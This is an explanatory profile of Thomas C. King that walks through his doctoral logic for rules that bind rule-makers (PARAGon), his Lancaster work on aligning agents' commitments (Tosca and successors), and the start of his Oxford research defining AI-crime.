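# Thomas C. King: His Path from Rules for Software Agents to the Study of AI Crime

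## Who is Thomas C. King, and how did he come to study rules for software agents?

Thomas C. King is a British computer scientist who has worked on the logic of laws and contracts and on the criminal uses of artificial intelligence (AI). He took his first degree at King's College London and his doctorate at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, where he defended his thesis in October 2016. He then held research posts at Lancaster University and the Oxford Internet Institute. *Artificial Intelligence Crime*, which he wrote at Oxford with Aggarwal and colleagues, examines the crimes that AI might make possible. After that he went into industry. TransitionZero, an organisation that works on the energy transition, lists him as a senior software engineer on its 2026 staff page, *Thomas King*.

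King earned his doctorate at Delft and then came to Oxford as a postdoctoral researcher, the title he is given in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Dr. Thomas King wins the 2018 Simon Award* (2018).

### From King's College London to Delft

The main record of King's early years is a short CV at the back of his thesis, *Governing Governance* (2016). He began a computer science degree at King's College London in 2008. After two years he left to work for the bank UBS as a software developer and architect (someone who decides how the parts of a large program fit together). He returned to the degree a year later and became interested in AI, particularly in using logic to represent what someone believes and how things change. He graduated with first-class honours, and his dissertation won the college's prize for the best in computer science in 2012. The CV doesn't give the dissertation's title or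 subject.

He then had to choose between a doctorate in sub-symbolic AI and one in symbolic AI. Sub-symbolic AI gets its results from processes that nobody spells out as statements. The CV's example is a genetic algorithm, which produces successive generations of candidate solutions and keeps the ones that score well. Symbolic AI starts from explicit statements, such as "whoever boards the train must hold a ticket", and derives conclusions from them by rules of logic, so a reader can check every step. King chose symbolic AI because, he wrote, he had become interested in "ascribing meaning with tangible and precise conceptualisations".

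That reason is a matter of taste. He did not predict which kind of AI would become more powerful, and the language models that have since made AI famous came from the other kind. He wrote the CV four years after the choice, so he may have tidied the story in hindsight, but the rest of the thesis fits his account well. Its introduction opens with Leibniz's hope that people in a dispute could sit down and calculate who is right, and its second chapter opens with Noam Chomsky's complaint about statistical work that ignores the structure of language.

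King arrived at Delft in 2012 without a settled research question. By his own account, he started in the broad area of reasoning about norms and institutions and read until he found a narrower problem. It had to be new to AI and useful to SHINE, the Delft project that funded his research and aimed to build large networks from sensors belonging to many different owners. In his acknowledgements, he thanks one of his supervisors, Birna van Riemsdijk, for giving him time to discover what interested him.

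### Software written by strangers

Philosophers disagree about what makes something an agent. Michael Bratman and others require it to act on intentions. Carl Ginet requires only that it can start an action spontaneously, and Daniel Dennett doubts that talk of mental attitudes is useful unless it helps predict what the thing will do. Computer scientists often use Michael Wooldridge's definition of an agent as software that can act in an environment to meet its own goals, which often come from its designer. King leaves the debate unsettled and takes from it only the point he needs, that an agent, whether a person or a program, acts on its own and nobody can fully control it from outside.

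A multi-agent system is a group of agents that act on each other, such as a nation state, a team of people and robots, or a set of programs that run sensors. Whoever sets up such a system usually wants something from it, but the agents may not cooperate. One example in the thesis is a network of mobile phones that measures sound levels to find out where crowds are forming. The phones' microphones must be on for this to work, but each owner would rather save the battery, and if they all keep their microphones off, nobody gets any data.

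A designer who writes all the agents can program them to cooperate, and even very simple agents can do so. King cites work in which agents with no memory, reacting only to what is in front of them, gather scattered objects together. But a designer cannot program people, or all the agents in what computer scientists call an open system. *A Formal Specification of Dynamic Protocols for Open Agent Systems* (Artikis, 2010) defines a system as open when parties with competing interests have built its agents and nobody can inspect an agent's internal state. Electronic marketplaces are a standard example. A bidding program there belongs to someone who wants to win, and the market's operator cannot read its code to check that it will follow the rules. The program may break them by accident or because its owner wrote it to.

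Law has always had to work under these conditions. A legislature cannot inspect or rewire citizens' minds, so it publishes rules, watches what people do and attaches consequences to their actions. Designers of open systems started to borrow from law for this reason. *Institutional AI* (2026) traces the borrowing to 1995, when Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz proposed "social laws", constraints that a designer places on every agent to prevent failures of coordination while leaving each one otherwise free. By 2006 the subject was called normative multi-agent systems, and Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2006), in *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems*, offered a more ambitious reason for it: norms are key to human social intelligence, so artificial agents that work with people may need them too. This may be right, but the fact that strangers wrote the agents' code is already enough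 reason to use norms.

### Norms, and two ways to uphold them

A norm is a rule that obliges, permits or forbids an action, and that the agent can break. Researchers in the field met in 2007 at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars. The definition they used, given in Dagstuhl's *Normative Multi-agent Systems*, describes a system whose agents can decide whether to follow the norms.

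King uses a railway to explain the two ways of getting agents to comply. Under regimentation, the railway company makes a breach impossible. It can put up a barrier that opens only for passengers with a ticket or, if the passengers are robots, program them so that they cannot board without one. Under enforcement, the company leaves the platform open and fines anyone it catches without a ticket. This needs a second norm, to pay the fine, which applies only once someone has broken the first, and perhaps a third, under which the guard removes from the train anyone who refuses to pay.

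King has two objections to regimentation. First, it requires someone who can build the barrier or program the agent, and in an open system there is often no such person. Second, a barrier cannot make exceptions, although an agent should sometimes break a rule, as when a driver speeds in an emergency. King therefore leaves regimentation out of his thesis and works with norms that agents can violate. But enforcing those norms works only if someone notices the breach and the penalty matters to the agent or its owner.

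Engineers still face this choice with today's AI agents. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) treats it as a decision about a system's architecture, and points out that existing software checks a design against building codes once, before construction, whereas agents that take decisions every day need their behaviour checked continuously. According to *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025), the norms of agents built on language models are rarely in formal logic, and their designers rely less on punishment after the act than on guidance before it and on the model's correcting itself. This approach differs from both of King's methods because it makes a breach less likely without making it impossible or penalising the agent.

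Enforcement also turns out to be hard to write down in logic. The best-known logic of obligation, Georg Henrik von Wright's standard deontic logic, writes O*p* for "*p* ought to be so" and treats a prohibition on *p* as O¬*p*, "it ought to be that not *p*". Now suppose that a village has two rules, in an example that King takes from the literature:

- There must be no fence: O¬*f*.
- If there is a fence, it must be a white one: *f* → O*w*.

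If somebody puts up a fence, *f* is true and O*w* follows from the second rule. But a white fence is a fence, and in this logic whatever an obligation entails is also obligatory, so O*f* follows too. There ought to be a fence, and by the first rule there ought not to be one. The two rules therefore lead to a contradiction in this logic, although any villager could accept both.

Logicians call rules like the second one contrary-to-duty norms, because they set out what to do once a duty has been broken. Rules that impose fines are also of this kind, so a logic meant for law has to cover them. One solution separates the obligations that hold on the face of it from those that hold all things considered, and lets the second rule displace the first once there is a fence. Another ranks situations from better to worse. The best has no fence and the second best has a white one, so the two obligations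 never conflict. Both solutions require the designer to give up the ordinary logical reading of "if … then".

### Institutions and what things count as

Norms usually come in sets, such as a law or a contract, and King, like others in his field, calls such a set an institution. The word has a broader meaning here than in everyday speech, where it suggests an organisation with a building and staff. The economist Douglass North defined institutions as rules of behaviour backed by rewards and punishments. The legal philosopher John Austin thought of law as rules that one individual lays down for others over whom he has power. For King, the rules can come from a legislature, two parties to a contract, or social acceptance alone, but he insists that an institution also gives social meaning to what people do, which neither definition mentions.

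King drew on the work of the American philosopher John Searle. On his profile page as a doctoral student, *Dr. Thomas King*, he described his subject as legal institutions "of the type Searle describes". Searle held that social reality rests on rules of the form "A counts as B in context C". Money is the usual example. A person holds a piece of paper with "10 euros" printed on it, some watermarks and a serial number. Those are brute facts, which are true whatever anybody thinks. The paper's status as money is an institutional fact, which is true only because, under a rule, paper of this kind counts as money in a particular state.

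Once the paper counts as money, its holder can buy things with it, which no fact about its ink or watermarks would explain. Other statuses bring duties. A person who counts as a police officer, for example, has to uphold the law. Searle claims that without counts-as rules there would be no institutional rights or obligations. King accepts this and adds a comparison with chess from the philosopher Mario Ricciardi. Nothing physical stops you from pushing a rook diagonally, but if you do, you are no longer playing chess, and the push doesn't count as a move.

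The same idea is useful to somebody building a marketplace for programs. The marketplace receives only messages, so its rules have to specify which message, from whom, counts as a bid or as the award of a contract. Artikis works through a small case in which several programs share one resource and a chair decides whose turn it is. A program with no request pending has the power to make one. If it asks again while the first request is still waiting, the second has no effect and the chair ignores it, but the program has done nothing forbidden and isn't penalized. The rules therefore have to separate whether a program is able to send a message, whether it is permitted to, and whether sending it changes anything, and permissions and prohibitions alone can't cover the last of these.

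Counts-as rules also keep the norms short. King follows the logicians Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot in holding that a legal system consists largely of definitions and secondarily of commands. If one rule counts a record of your phone calls as personal data, and another counts storing personal data without consent as disrespecting privacy, then the norm itself need only forbid disrespecting privacy. However, nobody can tell what the norm forbids without working through the definitions. The norm can also forbid an act in one context but not in another, since keeping the same record with your consent breaks no rule.

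King also had to choose how to represent a norm. A norm can take the form of a verdict, such as "boarding without a ticket counts as a violation", or it can create a duty, such as "boarding counts as taking on an obligation to pay". The difference hardly matters for a railway, but the second form makes the obligation itself an institutional fact, so another rule can refer to it and, for example, forbid anyone to impose it. King chose the second form because he wanted to reason about rules of that kind. The people who write laws and contracts are agents too, and the law has rules for them because they can take away rights they should have respected or try to change a rule without the required vote. By then, researchers had written a good deal of logic for the people and programs under the rules, but almost none for the people who made the rules.

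## What did his doctoral work with colleagues at Delft and Bath achieve?

King's doctoral work at Delft from 2012 to 2016 produced a logic for rules that bind rule-makers, programs that implement much of it, and a series of joint papers. On his profile page, he lists both the Interactive Intelligence group, in the computer science faculty, and the ICT section of the faculty of technology, policy and management. Virginia Dignum and Birna van Riemsdijk supervised him, and Catholijn Jonker was his promotor, the professor formally responsible for a Dutch doctorate. He defended his thesis on 27 October 2016. His examiners included van der Torre, a co-author of the 2006 introduction to normative multi-agent systems.

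### Phones, radars and their owners' terms

SHINE, the sensor project that paid for the research, aimed to answer questions such as how to cross a city while avoiding floods. The data would come from phones, weather radars and people willing to photograph the sky. King argues that no single set of rules would suit all these contributors. Phone owners might put their data into a common pool and draw on it in return, while organisations with radars might prefer to trade. He therefore proposed a few higher-level rules requiring every sub-network to collect useful data and punish members who supply bad data, with the members deciding the rest. Political scientists call this multi-level governance, in which higher institutions regulate how lower ones may be designed, as a rights charter does with national laws.

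TU Delft's list of King's papers begins in 2013 with work on "use policies", in which owners specify what contracts may require of their agents. A 2015 chapter extended the idea to requests to use things people own. A contract is a set of rules and a use policy is a rule about contracts, so these papers already dealt with a small version of the thesis's problem. King returned to use policies in a prototype, a simulated network for collecting rain data, which automatically rejects any contract that breaks a phone owner's policy.

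### What came from Bath

During his doctorate, King visited the University of Bath to work with Julian Padget, Marina De Vos and Tingting Li. They introduced him to their research on institutions, which used a language called InstAL (Institution Action Language). A description in InstAL lists the events that can happen and the facts that can hold, such as "Ada has consented", which stays true until an event ends it. Counts-as rules connect the events and facts. Given a sequence of events, the software works out which facts and duties hold after each one.

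King compared ten approaches before choosing InstAL, mainly because its descriptions run as logic programs, which Li and her colleagues already had a technique for repairing. He changed the language so that whatever the rules don't forbid is permitted, whereas the original InstAL forbids whatever they don't permit. He also added norms about other norms, and a way to translate a concrete norm into a more abstract one. King's institutions are arranged one above the other, whereas Li had studied institutions that stand side by side and make conflicting demands on the same agents.

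King says in his acknowledgements that his joint papers with colleagues at Delft and Bath "greatly influenced" his thesis, and three of its four main technical chapters draw on them. The first paper, *A Framework for Institutions Governing Institutions*, had seven authors and appeared in 2015 at AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents. Six of the seven also wrote a paper on repairing institutions, for the COIN workshop held the same year. A longer account of compliance checking had been submitted to a journal when the thesis went to press, and TU Delft lists a 2017 journal article by the same seven people.

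### From a duty to store call records to a breach of privacy

King named his framework PARAGon, for Practical Automated Reasoning for Assessing Governance. Its main test was a real legal dispute. In 2006 the European Union issued the Data Retention Directive, which required member states to make phone and internet companies keep their customers' metadata, such as the time and place of a call, for six months to two years. The United Kingdom responded in 2009 with regulations that set the period at twelve months. In 2014 the European Court of Justice annulled the directive for violating the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

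A program can check the British regulations against the directive mostly by comparing numbers. Checking them against the Charter is harder, because the Charter protects privacy and the fair processing of data but doesn't mention call records. Judges use interpretation to decide how those rights apply to call records, and King wanted to write down how they do it.

He writes obl(*a*, *d*) for a duty to do *a* no later than *d*, and pro(*a*, *d*) for a ban on doing *a* before *d*. Either *a* or *d* can itself be a norm. The formula obl(obl(*store*, *now*), *now*) therefore means that there must immediately be a duty to store something immediately. A directive works this way because it obliges a state to oblige someone else. The state breaches it by failing to impose the duty, whatever the phone companies do. King contrasts this with a logic by Boella and van der Torre in which a higher norm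 counts as broken only once somebody has broken the lower one, which is too late for a legislature that wants to check a bill before passing it.

The translation into abstract terms uses the counts-as rules and treats duties and bans differently. Suppose *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ are all the acts that count as *b*.

- A duty to do any one of them is also a duty to do *b*. Storing metadata counts as storing personal data, so a company that must store metadata must store personal data.
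- A ban on one of them is not yet a ban on *b*. A company that may not store metadata could still store the content of calls, which is personal data too. Only bans on all of *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ together amount to a ban on *b*.

The same reasoning applies to norms inside other norms. When a customer called Ada uses her phone, the argument against the directive runs as follows:

1. The directive obliges the UK to oblige Ada's provider to store her metadata.
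2. Metadata counts as personal data, so the directive obliges the UK to oblige the provider to store her personal data.
3. Ada has not consented, and storing personal data without consent counts as non-consensual processing. The directive therefore obliges the UK to oblige non-consensual processing.
4. Under the Charter, a duty to process data without consent counts as unfair processing, so the directive obliges unfair processing.
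5. Obliging unfair processing itself counts as unfair processing, which the Charter forbids.

The last step moves from what must happen to what is the case, which can look like a trick. King answers that "unfair data processing" is an abstract label that can cover a law as well as an act. He needs some step like this because the Charter bans unfair processing but does not address laws that require it.

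He ran the three institutions through six events. Ada uses her phone and the provider stores the metadata. A law enforcement official, Charles, asks for it. Ada then consents to the processing of her data, uses the phone again, and the provider stores the new metadata. The British regulations met every requirement that the directive imposed along the way. The directive itself broke four of the Charter's prohibitions after Ada's first call:

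- It required unfair processing.
- It disrespected her privacy.
- It left her data unprotected, since nothing required anyone to anonymise it.
- It escaped control by an independent authority, since nothing kept the data inside the EU.

After the second call it broke only three, because Ada's consent had removed the unfairness.

The program's result matched the Court's ruling against the directive, but this is weak evidence for the framework. King took some of his definitions from the judgment itself, including the one that makes metadata personal data. He also kept revising the framework until its results on his case studies matched real judgments or his own intuitions, so those cases could not test it independently. The Court also reasoned differently, finding that the directive's interference with privacy and data protection was disproportionate to its aim of fighting serious crime, whereas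 PARAGon has no step for weighing one thing against another. In King's version of the Charter, any duty on a provider to store personal data disrespects privacy, with or without consent, so even a law requiring phone companies to keep their customers' billing addresses would fail.

Still, the run shows that a short list of explicit rules is enough for an argument that leads from a storage duty to a fundamental right. Someone who rejects the conclusion can point to the definition they disagree with, which is what King wanted from formal logic.

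### Handing the check to a solver

King wrote the working version in answer set programming. The programmer states logical rules, and a solver finds every set of facts that satisfies them and contains only facts that some rule supports. In King's introductory example, an animal that lays eggs is a bird unless it is a reptile, and a reptile unless it is a bird. Slinky lays eggs, so the solver returns two answer sets, one in which Slinky is a bird and one in which it is a reptile.

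For a set of laws, each answer set is a possible history, with the events, facts and duties at every step. The user can supply the events, as King did for Ada, or let the solver try every sequence up to a chosen length. The user can also ask only for histories in which the lower institution breaches the higher one. If the solver finds none, the design complies in every history up to that length. Checking every history is more useful to a legislature than checking one example, because a law may be harmless until somebody withholds consent.

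King proved that the program is sound and complete. Soundness means that every answer set corresponds to a history that his mathematical definitions produce, and completeness means that every such history has a matching answer set. For a given sequence of events, the solver therefore reports exactly the breaches that the definitions contain. The theorems don't show that the definitions are good law. King promises that legislators could predict a court's verdict, provided that they and the court start from the same rules, including the unwritten ones about what concepts mean. Lawyers often disagree about those unwritten rules. For example, the directive requires companies to hand over data without "undue delay", and the program can check this only because King decided that a delay becomes undue after one month.

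King acknowledges two technical weaknesses. If an institution contradicts itself, for instance because A counts as B only where B does not hold, his definitions may give no result. He blames the institution's design but concedes that "inconsistent information is a fact of life", and he leaves a more tolerant version for later. The second weakness comes from answer set programming, where he sees no way for one rule to inspect another. His compiler therefore has to write out the translation from concrete to abstract norms case by case, and it must recompile the whole description whenever a designer changes the institution.

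### The smallest repair

A legislator who learns that a bill breaches a higher law will want to know how to fix it. Suppose a higher institution allows duties to supply personal information only if they fall on adults, while a lower one imposes such a duty on everybody. Deleting the lower rule would remove the breach, but then nobody would have to supply anything. King prefers to add the condition "if the person is an adult", which also removes the breach and keeps most of what the legislator wanted.

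To make a computer prefer narrowing a rule to deleting it, King had to define the size of a change. He measures a change by its consequences rather than by the number of edits to the text, because deleting a rule is a single edit but may undo everything the rule achieved. His program compares the facts and duties that hold at each moment under the original and repaired rules, and counts those that appear or disappear. If a rule places a duty on ten adults and two children at some moment, deleting it removes twelve duties, while narrowing it to adults removes two.

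The search uses inductive logic programming, a branch of machine learning that finds logical rules that fit given examples. King's compiler attaches a switch to each possible edit, so the solver can delete a rule, add one, or add or remove a condition. He rules out any repair that leaves the lower institution in breach of the higher one, and the solver selects the remaining repair with the lowest penalty. If two repairs have the same penalty, the program selects the one that makes the rules more general.

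He tried this on an imagined network of phones that records sound levels and is subject to a government's rules. Three events exposed three breaches: Ada entered a private street, the network requested her location, and it then requested the location of Bertrand, a child.

| Breach of the government's rules | Repair |
|---|---|
| The network fined Ada for entering a street, because a faulty rule treated entering any place as an offence | Delete the faulty rule |
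| It forbade her to switch off her microphone in a private place | Add a rule that lifts the ban when she enters a private place and another that restores it when she leaves |
| It obliged Bertrand to share his location | Limit the duty to people who are not children |

The microphone repair shows why King counts consequences. It adds two new rules when one deletion would have been enough, but it keeps the ban in force wherever the government allows it.

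The program's repairs are certain to work only for the sequence of events the user supplied, so a different sequence could expose a new breach. To keep the search manageable, King had the program fix one breach at a time and then checked that the repairs worked together. He also limited how many new rules it could add, and says that a smaller repair may exist outside the range it searched. More seriously, the program works only when both institutions use equally abstract terms. Changing a definition would change the translation of every norm that depends on it, and King left that problem aside. The program therefore can't repair something like the Data Retention Directive, where the problem arose because "privacy" is a more abstract term than "call records". For larger searches he suggests trying genetic algorithms, which he had passed over when he chose symbolic AI for his doctorate.

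### When a change to the law is really a change

The last main part of the thesis is about rules for making and changing other rules, which the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called secondary rules. Breaking such a rule does not always prevent a law from being made. If a parliament passes a law that breaches a rights charter, the law stands at least until a court annuls it, but if the parliament skips the vote, there is no law. This part of the thesis comes from a paper that King wrote with Dignum and Jonker for ECAI 2016, the European conference on AI.

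King also writes secondary rules in the counts-as form, such as "a majority vote counts as enacting the bill". Writing a new law into the rule book without the vote does not change the law. Earlier logics had dealt with laws that change over time, or with rules about who may change them, but according to King none had combined the two.

The combination is difficult because a change can apply retroactively. In one of his examples, a monarch and a parliament can both make laws. The monarch enacts a law that all fences must be white. Parliament later repeals the monarch's power to make laws and backdates the repeal to before the fence law. This means the fence law was never validly enacted, so the duty to paint fences disappears. If the monarch had used the same power to change who could vote in parliament, later laws might become invalid too.

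King handles this with two timelines, one for what is true in society at each moment and one for which version of the rules applies. A backdated change alters an old version of the rules. This may alter the facts of that time, which may in turn affect whether a later change was valid. When changes conflict, the most recent one takes priority, so parliament's repeal overrides the monarch's earlier law.

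Sometimes the validity of a rule change depends on its effects. King cites a British law that retroactively taxed UK residents on business partnerships abroad, and compares it with the European Convention on Human Rights, which doesn't allow a new law to make a past act criminal. To apply that restriction, one has to suppose that the change has been made, check whether it would turn anyone into an offender, and reject it if so. King therefore lets a secondary rule depend on the hypothetical effects of a change as well as on present and past facts. The result in his logic depends on his description of the tax law as criminalising people, although owing back tax is not necessarily a crime.

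King had a use for this work in SHINE, where the members of a sensor network might vote to share their data instead of trading it, or to let elected technicians make the rules. That second decision would also change who could validly amend the rules next, which the software would have to track.

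## What did he work on at Lancaster?

King joined Lancaster University as a Senior Research Associate in the School of Computing and Communications in September 2016, the month before he defended his thesis. He had become interested in work that was both formal and practical through his visits to Bath, and wrote in his CV that he took the post to do more of it. He described his subject as reasoning about social commitments, the promises that agents make to each other. He hoped to use these commitments in databases, in software that runs without a central controller, and in checking how agents might interact.

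A British project called Turtles supported his research. The project aimed to bring contracts based on commitments to distributed computing, according to UKRI's *Turtles*, the national research funder's page for a sister grant. Programmers could already specify the order in which messages may be exchanged, but those rules don't record what one party owes another.

Commitments have the opposite gap, since they record what agents owe each other but not which messages to send. *Tosca* (2017), King's main publication from Lancaster, offers a way to derive the missing messages. He wrote it with Akın Günay and Amit Chopra, also at Lancaster, and Munindar Singh of North Carolina State University, and it appeared at IJCAI, a leading AI conference.

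### The parts of a promise

A commitment has a debtor, who makes the promise, a creditor, who receives it, a condition and a result. In the paper's example, a merchant promises a customer that if she pays within ten units of time of his quote, the goods will ship within five units of her payment. The merchant is the debtor, although it is the customer who pays. If the units are days, the promise can go through these stages:

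| Stage | What has happened |
|---|---|
| Created | The merchant has sent a quote |
| Detached | The customer has paid within ten days, so the merchant now owes her the goods |
| Expired | Ten days have passed without payment, and the promise has lapsed |
| Discharged | The goods have shipped within five days of the payment |
| Violated | The customer has paid in time, but the goods have not shipped within five days |

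In King's thesis, duties mostly came from a law or a government, but here the merchant takes on the duty himself by sending a quote. The paper compares its approach to Searle's distinction between counts-as rules and norms.

### How two agents come to disagree

Each agent keeps its own log of the messages it has sent and received, and uses it to work out which promises are in force. The agents have no shared record of the sale. Messages take time to arrive, and two agents may see them in different orders, so their conclusions can differ.

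Some differences are harmless. Just after the merchant sends his quote, he knows that he has made a promise and the customer does not, but she can't be disappointed by a promise she hasn't heard of. The trouble starts when the creditor expects more than the debtor knows about. King and his co-authors therefore call two agents aligned if they meet two conditions:

- Whenever the creditor can infer that the promise is created, detached or violated, the debtor can infer it too.
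- Whenever the debtor can infer that the promise is discharged or expired, the creditor can infer it too.

The definition is deliberately lopsided. The stages in the first condition strengthen what the creditor expects, and those in the second weaken it. The definition therefore allows a merchant who hasn't heard that the goods were delivered to go on believing he owes them. This may waste his time, but it doesn't leave the customer waiting for goods that the merchant doesn't know he owes.

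Chopra and Singh (2015), in *Generalized Commitment Alignment*, had already worked on keeping agents aligned when messages are delayed. Tosca extends their work to deadlines, to promises that depend on other promises, and to more stages of a promise's life. Their method required agents to run certain algorithms, which restricted how the agents' owners could build them. Tosca only adds messages to the protocol, so it is better suited to open systems, where strangers write the agents.

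### The two languages

Tosca joins two existing specification languages. One of them, Cupid, describes commitments. It treats each agent's log as a database, so a query can check whether a commitment is detached.

The other language, BSPL (the Blindingly Simple Protocol Language), describes information protocols. An information protocol never states the order of messages directly. For each message, it lists what the sender must already know and what new information the message creates. The paper's main example is a sale in which the customer pays an escrow service, which holds the money until the goods have shipped:

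| Message | From and to | Sender must know | Message creates |
|---|---|---|---|
| quote | Merchant to customer | Nothing | Order number, item, price |
| payEscrow | Customer to escrow | Order number | Payment number |
| requestShip | Merchant to shipper | Order number | Request number |
| ship | Shipper to customer | Order number | Shipping number |
| payTransfer | Escrow to merchant | Order number, payment number | Transfer number |

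The customer can't pay before she has a quote, because she wouldn't know the order number. But the merchant can ask for shipping as soon as he has sent the quote, since he needs only the order number for that. In a simpler version of the sale, where the customer pays the merchant directly, a designer could make him wait for payment by requiring him to know the payment number first. This would change when he can act, but not what he has promised. The designer can also change the promise without changing the protocol.

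### The missing message

Suppose the merchant sends a quote on day 0 and the customer pays the escrow service on day 3. By her log, the promise is detached and the goods must ship by day 8. The merchant's log contains only his quote, because the payment went to the escrow service. As far as he can tell, she still has a week to pay and he owes her nothing yet. On day 11, she will conclude that he broke his promise, while he will conclude that it lapsed because she never paid.

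If the customer had paid the merchant directly, the disagreement would have ended when her payment arrived. With escrow, no message in the protocol can end it, so Tosca adds a notice from her to him that repeats the order number and the payment number. Once he receives it, both can infer that he owes her the goods.

To find such gaps, the method uses instructions of the form al(*a*, *E*, *b*), meaning that if agent *a* can infer event *E*, agent *b* must be able to learn of it. For the escrow sale, it works as follows:

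1. It turns the promise into five instructions, one for each stage. One of them is al(customer, detached, merchant).
2. It replaces "detached" with the events that make it true, a quote and a payment to escrow within ten days of the quote.
3. It splits these into single messages, which gives al(customer, quote, merchant) and al(customer, payEscrow, merchant). The merchant needs both, since he can't tell whether a payment was on time without the date of the quote.
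4. It checks whether the merchant already sends or receives each message. He sends the quote, so that instruction needs nothing more. He neither sends nor receives payEscrow, so the method adds a notice to him from its original sender, the customer.

Exceptions need information to flow both ways. Suppose a shipper keeps its promise to a merchant by shipping on time, unless the merchant reports damage. If the shipper doesn't know about the report, it will believe it has kept the promise, and repeating that it shipped won't convince the merchant. The method therefore ensures that the merchant can learn of the shipment and the shipper can learn of the damage.

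One promise can also depend on another. The escrow service promises to pay the merchant within five days after he keeps his promise to the customer. To know when this payment is due, the service has to know about the quote and the shipment, but it sees neither in the original protocol. Tosca has the merchant forward the quote to it and the shipper send it a notice of shipment. The merchant also needs a shipment notice, which appears in the paper's diagram but not in its printed protocol. The omission looks like a misprint, because the rules generate that notice.

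The method generates the extra messages for each promise separately and then combines them with the original protocol. If two promises need the same notice, the agent sends it only once.

### What the theorems prove

The first of the paper's two theorems is that extending a protocol with Tosca preserves its safety and liveness. A protocol is safe if agents never receive conflicting values for the same item of information, and live if agents can always go on to complete it. Tosca preserves both properties because a notice repeats information that already exists, and the only new item it creates is its own identifier, which no other message uses.

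The second theorem is the main result. For any promise in the set, every sequence of messages that the extended protocol allows can be continued, still within the protocol, until debtor and creditor are aligned about that promise. Agents can therefore always repair a disagreement by sending more messages.

This is weaker than the guaranteed alignment described in the paper's introduction. The theorem shows that the agents can reach agreement, but they may still choose not to send the notices. King and colleagues acknowledge this in their conclusion, where they describe alignment as possible but not regimented, using "regimented" as King's thesis does. In the escrow sale, the customer has a good reason to send her notice, because she wants her goods. The shipper has less reason to write to the escrow service, since it is neither debtor nor creditor in either promise.

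The theorems also cover only agents that obey the protocol. They don't cover a customer who invents a payment number and sends the merchant a false notice, and the merchant has no way to check her claim against the escrow service's log. The designer of an open marketplace would have to deal with such fraud separately.

For deadlines, the paper also assumes that news always arrives in time for both sides to draw the same conclusion. This is needed because each agent dates a message by when it learned of it. If the customer pays on day 9 but her notice reaches the merchant on day 12, his log shows a late payment and he concludes that the promise has expired. Drawing on earlier work by Stephen Cranefield, the paper recommends making time limits about ten times longer than the largest message delay or difference between clocks. That is easy for parcels but would be restrictive for programs that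 trade in fractions of a second.

The paper only outlines its proofs, and all its examples are sales. It reports no experiment, so it doesn't show how many extra messages a large contract would need or whether programmers would find the method useful. It proposes trying health care and government contracts next, and leaves open how well the method would work with existing languages for programming agents.

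### Clouseau and Azorus

Chopra and Singh continued this line of research without King. Tosca extends a protocol that somebody has already written. *Clouseau* (Singh and Chopra, 2020) instead generates the whole protocol from a designer's list of the promises, the events they refer to, what each agent can do, and what counts as finishing.

Their example is NetBill, a protocol for selling digital media. In the original, the buyer asks for a quote, receives it, accepts, receives an encrypted file, pays, and then gets the key, always in that order. The generated protocol relaxes this order, since no promise depended on it. The seller can also send an unsolicited quote, and after the buyer accepts, payment and delivery can happen in either order.

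Clouseau also handles alignment differently, and in its simplest version every message goes to every participant, so nobody needs a forwarded notice. This is easier to specify than Tosca's targeted notices, but participants get messages they don't need, and it might reveal more than a business wants to share. Singh and Chopra also describe how to send each message only to those who need it. They prove, again in outline, that the generated protocol allows exactly the interactions the designer specified and is safe and live. They left a practical trial for later. Although both had worked on Tosca, their paper doesn't cite it.

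*Azorus* (Chopra, Baldoni and colleagues, 2025) addresses how to program the agents themselves. It uses Jason, a language in which an agent has beliefs and goals and carries out plans when these change. The developer writes the commitments in Cupid, the protocol in BSPL and the agent's own decisions in Jason. Azorus then generates the code that connects them, so that the agent can track which messages it may send and the status of each of its commitments.

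The paper's example shows why an agent needs both kinds of information. A seller that checks only whether money has arrived may ship goods even though the payment came after its offer expired, while one that keeps its promises but ignores the protocol may send both the goods and a refund. The example protocol has only six messages, but they can play out in 658 ways, too many for a programmer to work through by hand.

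Azorus is working software, and Chopra and colleagues have published its code. It belongs to a larger set of programs for building agents on information protocols, which Chopra, Christie and Singh (2025) present in *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols*. But Azorus doesn't make sure that two agents agree about a promise. Its developers suggest adding a technique such as Tosca to do that, but they had not yet built such a combination.

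## What did he do at Oxford, and where did he go afterwards?

After Lancaster, King joined the Digital Ethics Lab at the Oxford Internet Institute as a postdoctoral researcher on a project called Ethical and Social Implications of AI, where he wrote with the philosophers Luciano Floridi and Mariarosaria Taddeo. He had designed rules and promises at Delft and Lancaster for agents that might break them, and he now studied what could happen when such agents, or the people using them, break the criminal law.

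The exact dates of the post aren't public. He held it by 9 February 2018, when the Oxford Internet Institute announced that he had won an award. TransitionZero says he spent two years in total at Lancaster and Oxford, which would mean he left around autumn 2018. But the literature search for his second Oxford paper ran until May 2019, so he either stayed longer or kept working with the group after leaving.

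### The Simon Award

The prize was the 2018 Herbert A. Simon Award for Outstanding Research in Computing and Philosophy. The International Association for Computing and Philosophy (IACAP) gives it to researchers who finished their doctorates within the past ten years and whose work is likely to reshape debates between the two fields (McKinlay, 2018, *Call for Nominations*). Taddeo had won it in 2010.

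The association's president described the logic of legal change from King's doctorate and his new research on AI's role in crime (Berkich, in *2018 Simon Award*). The main paper from that research came out a year later, so the board was partly judging work in progress.

King was due to give the award's keynote address in Warsaw in June 2018, but he cancelled for personal reasons, and IACAP (2018) announced that Thomas M. Powers would accept the award for him. The address would have let him present his own views. His two main Oxford papers each have four authors and don't separate his opinions from those of his colleagues.

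### What counts as AI-crime

King and colleagues define a crime as any act or omission that English criminal law punishes, and an AI-crime as one in which AI plays an essential part. They use "essential" in a weaker sense than "necessary". They compare it to transport, which is essential for getting from Paris to Rome even though one could walk. A fraud therefore counts as an AI-crime if it would probably not have happened without AI, even if a criminal could have committed it by hand.

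Their definition of AI comes from the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop, which founded the field. Under this definition, AI means making a machine behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human, whether or not the machine thinks. A self-steering submarine and a fairly simple social media bot can both qualify.

In October 2017 they searched five academic databases for papers on AI and crime. Most of the results were about using AI to catch criminals, so they searched again for each area of crime in *Archbold*, the standard reference book for criminal lawyers in the United Kingdom. They found nothing significant on nine areas, including money laundering, firearms and criminal damage. The literature on the other five was often sparse. For sexual offences, they took the first 50 results from Google Scholar and found two more papers in the other four databases.

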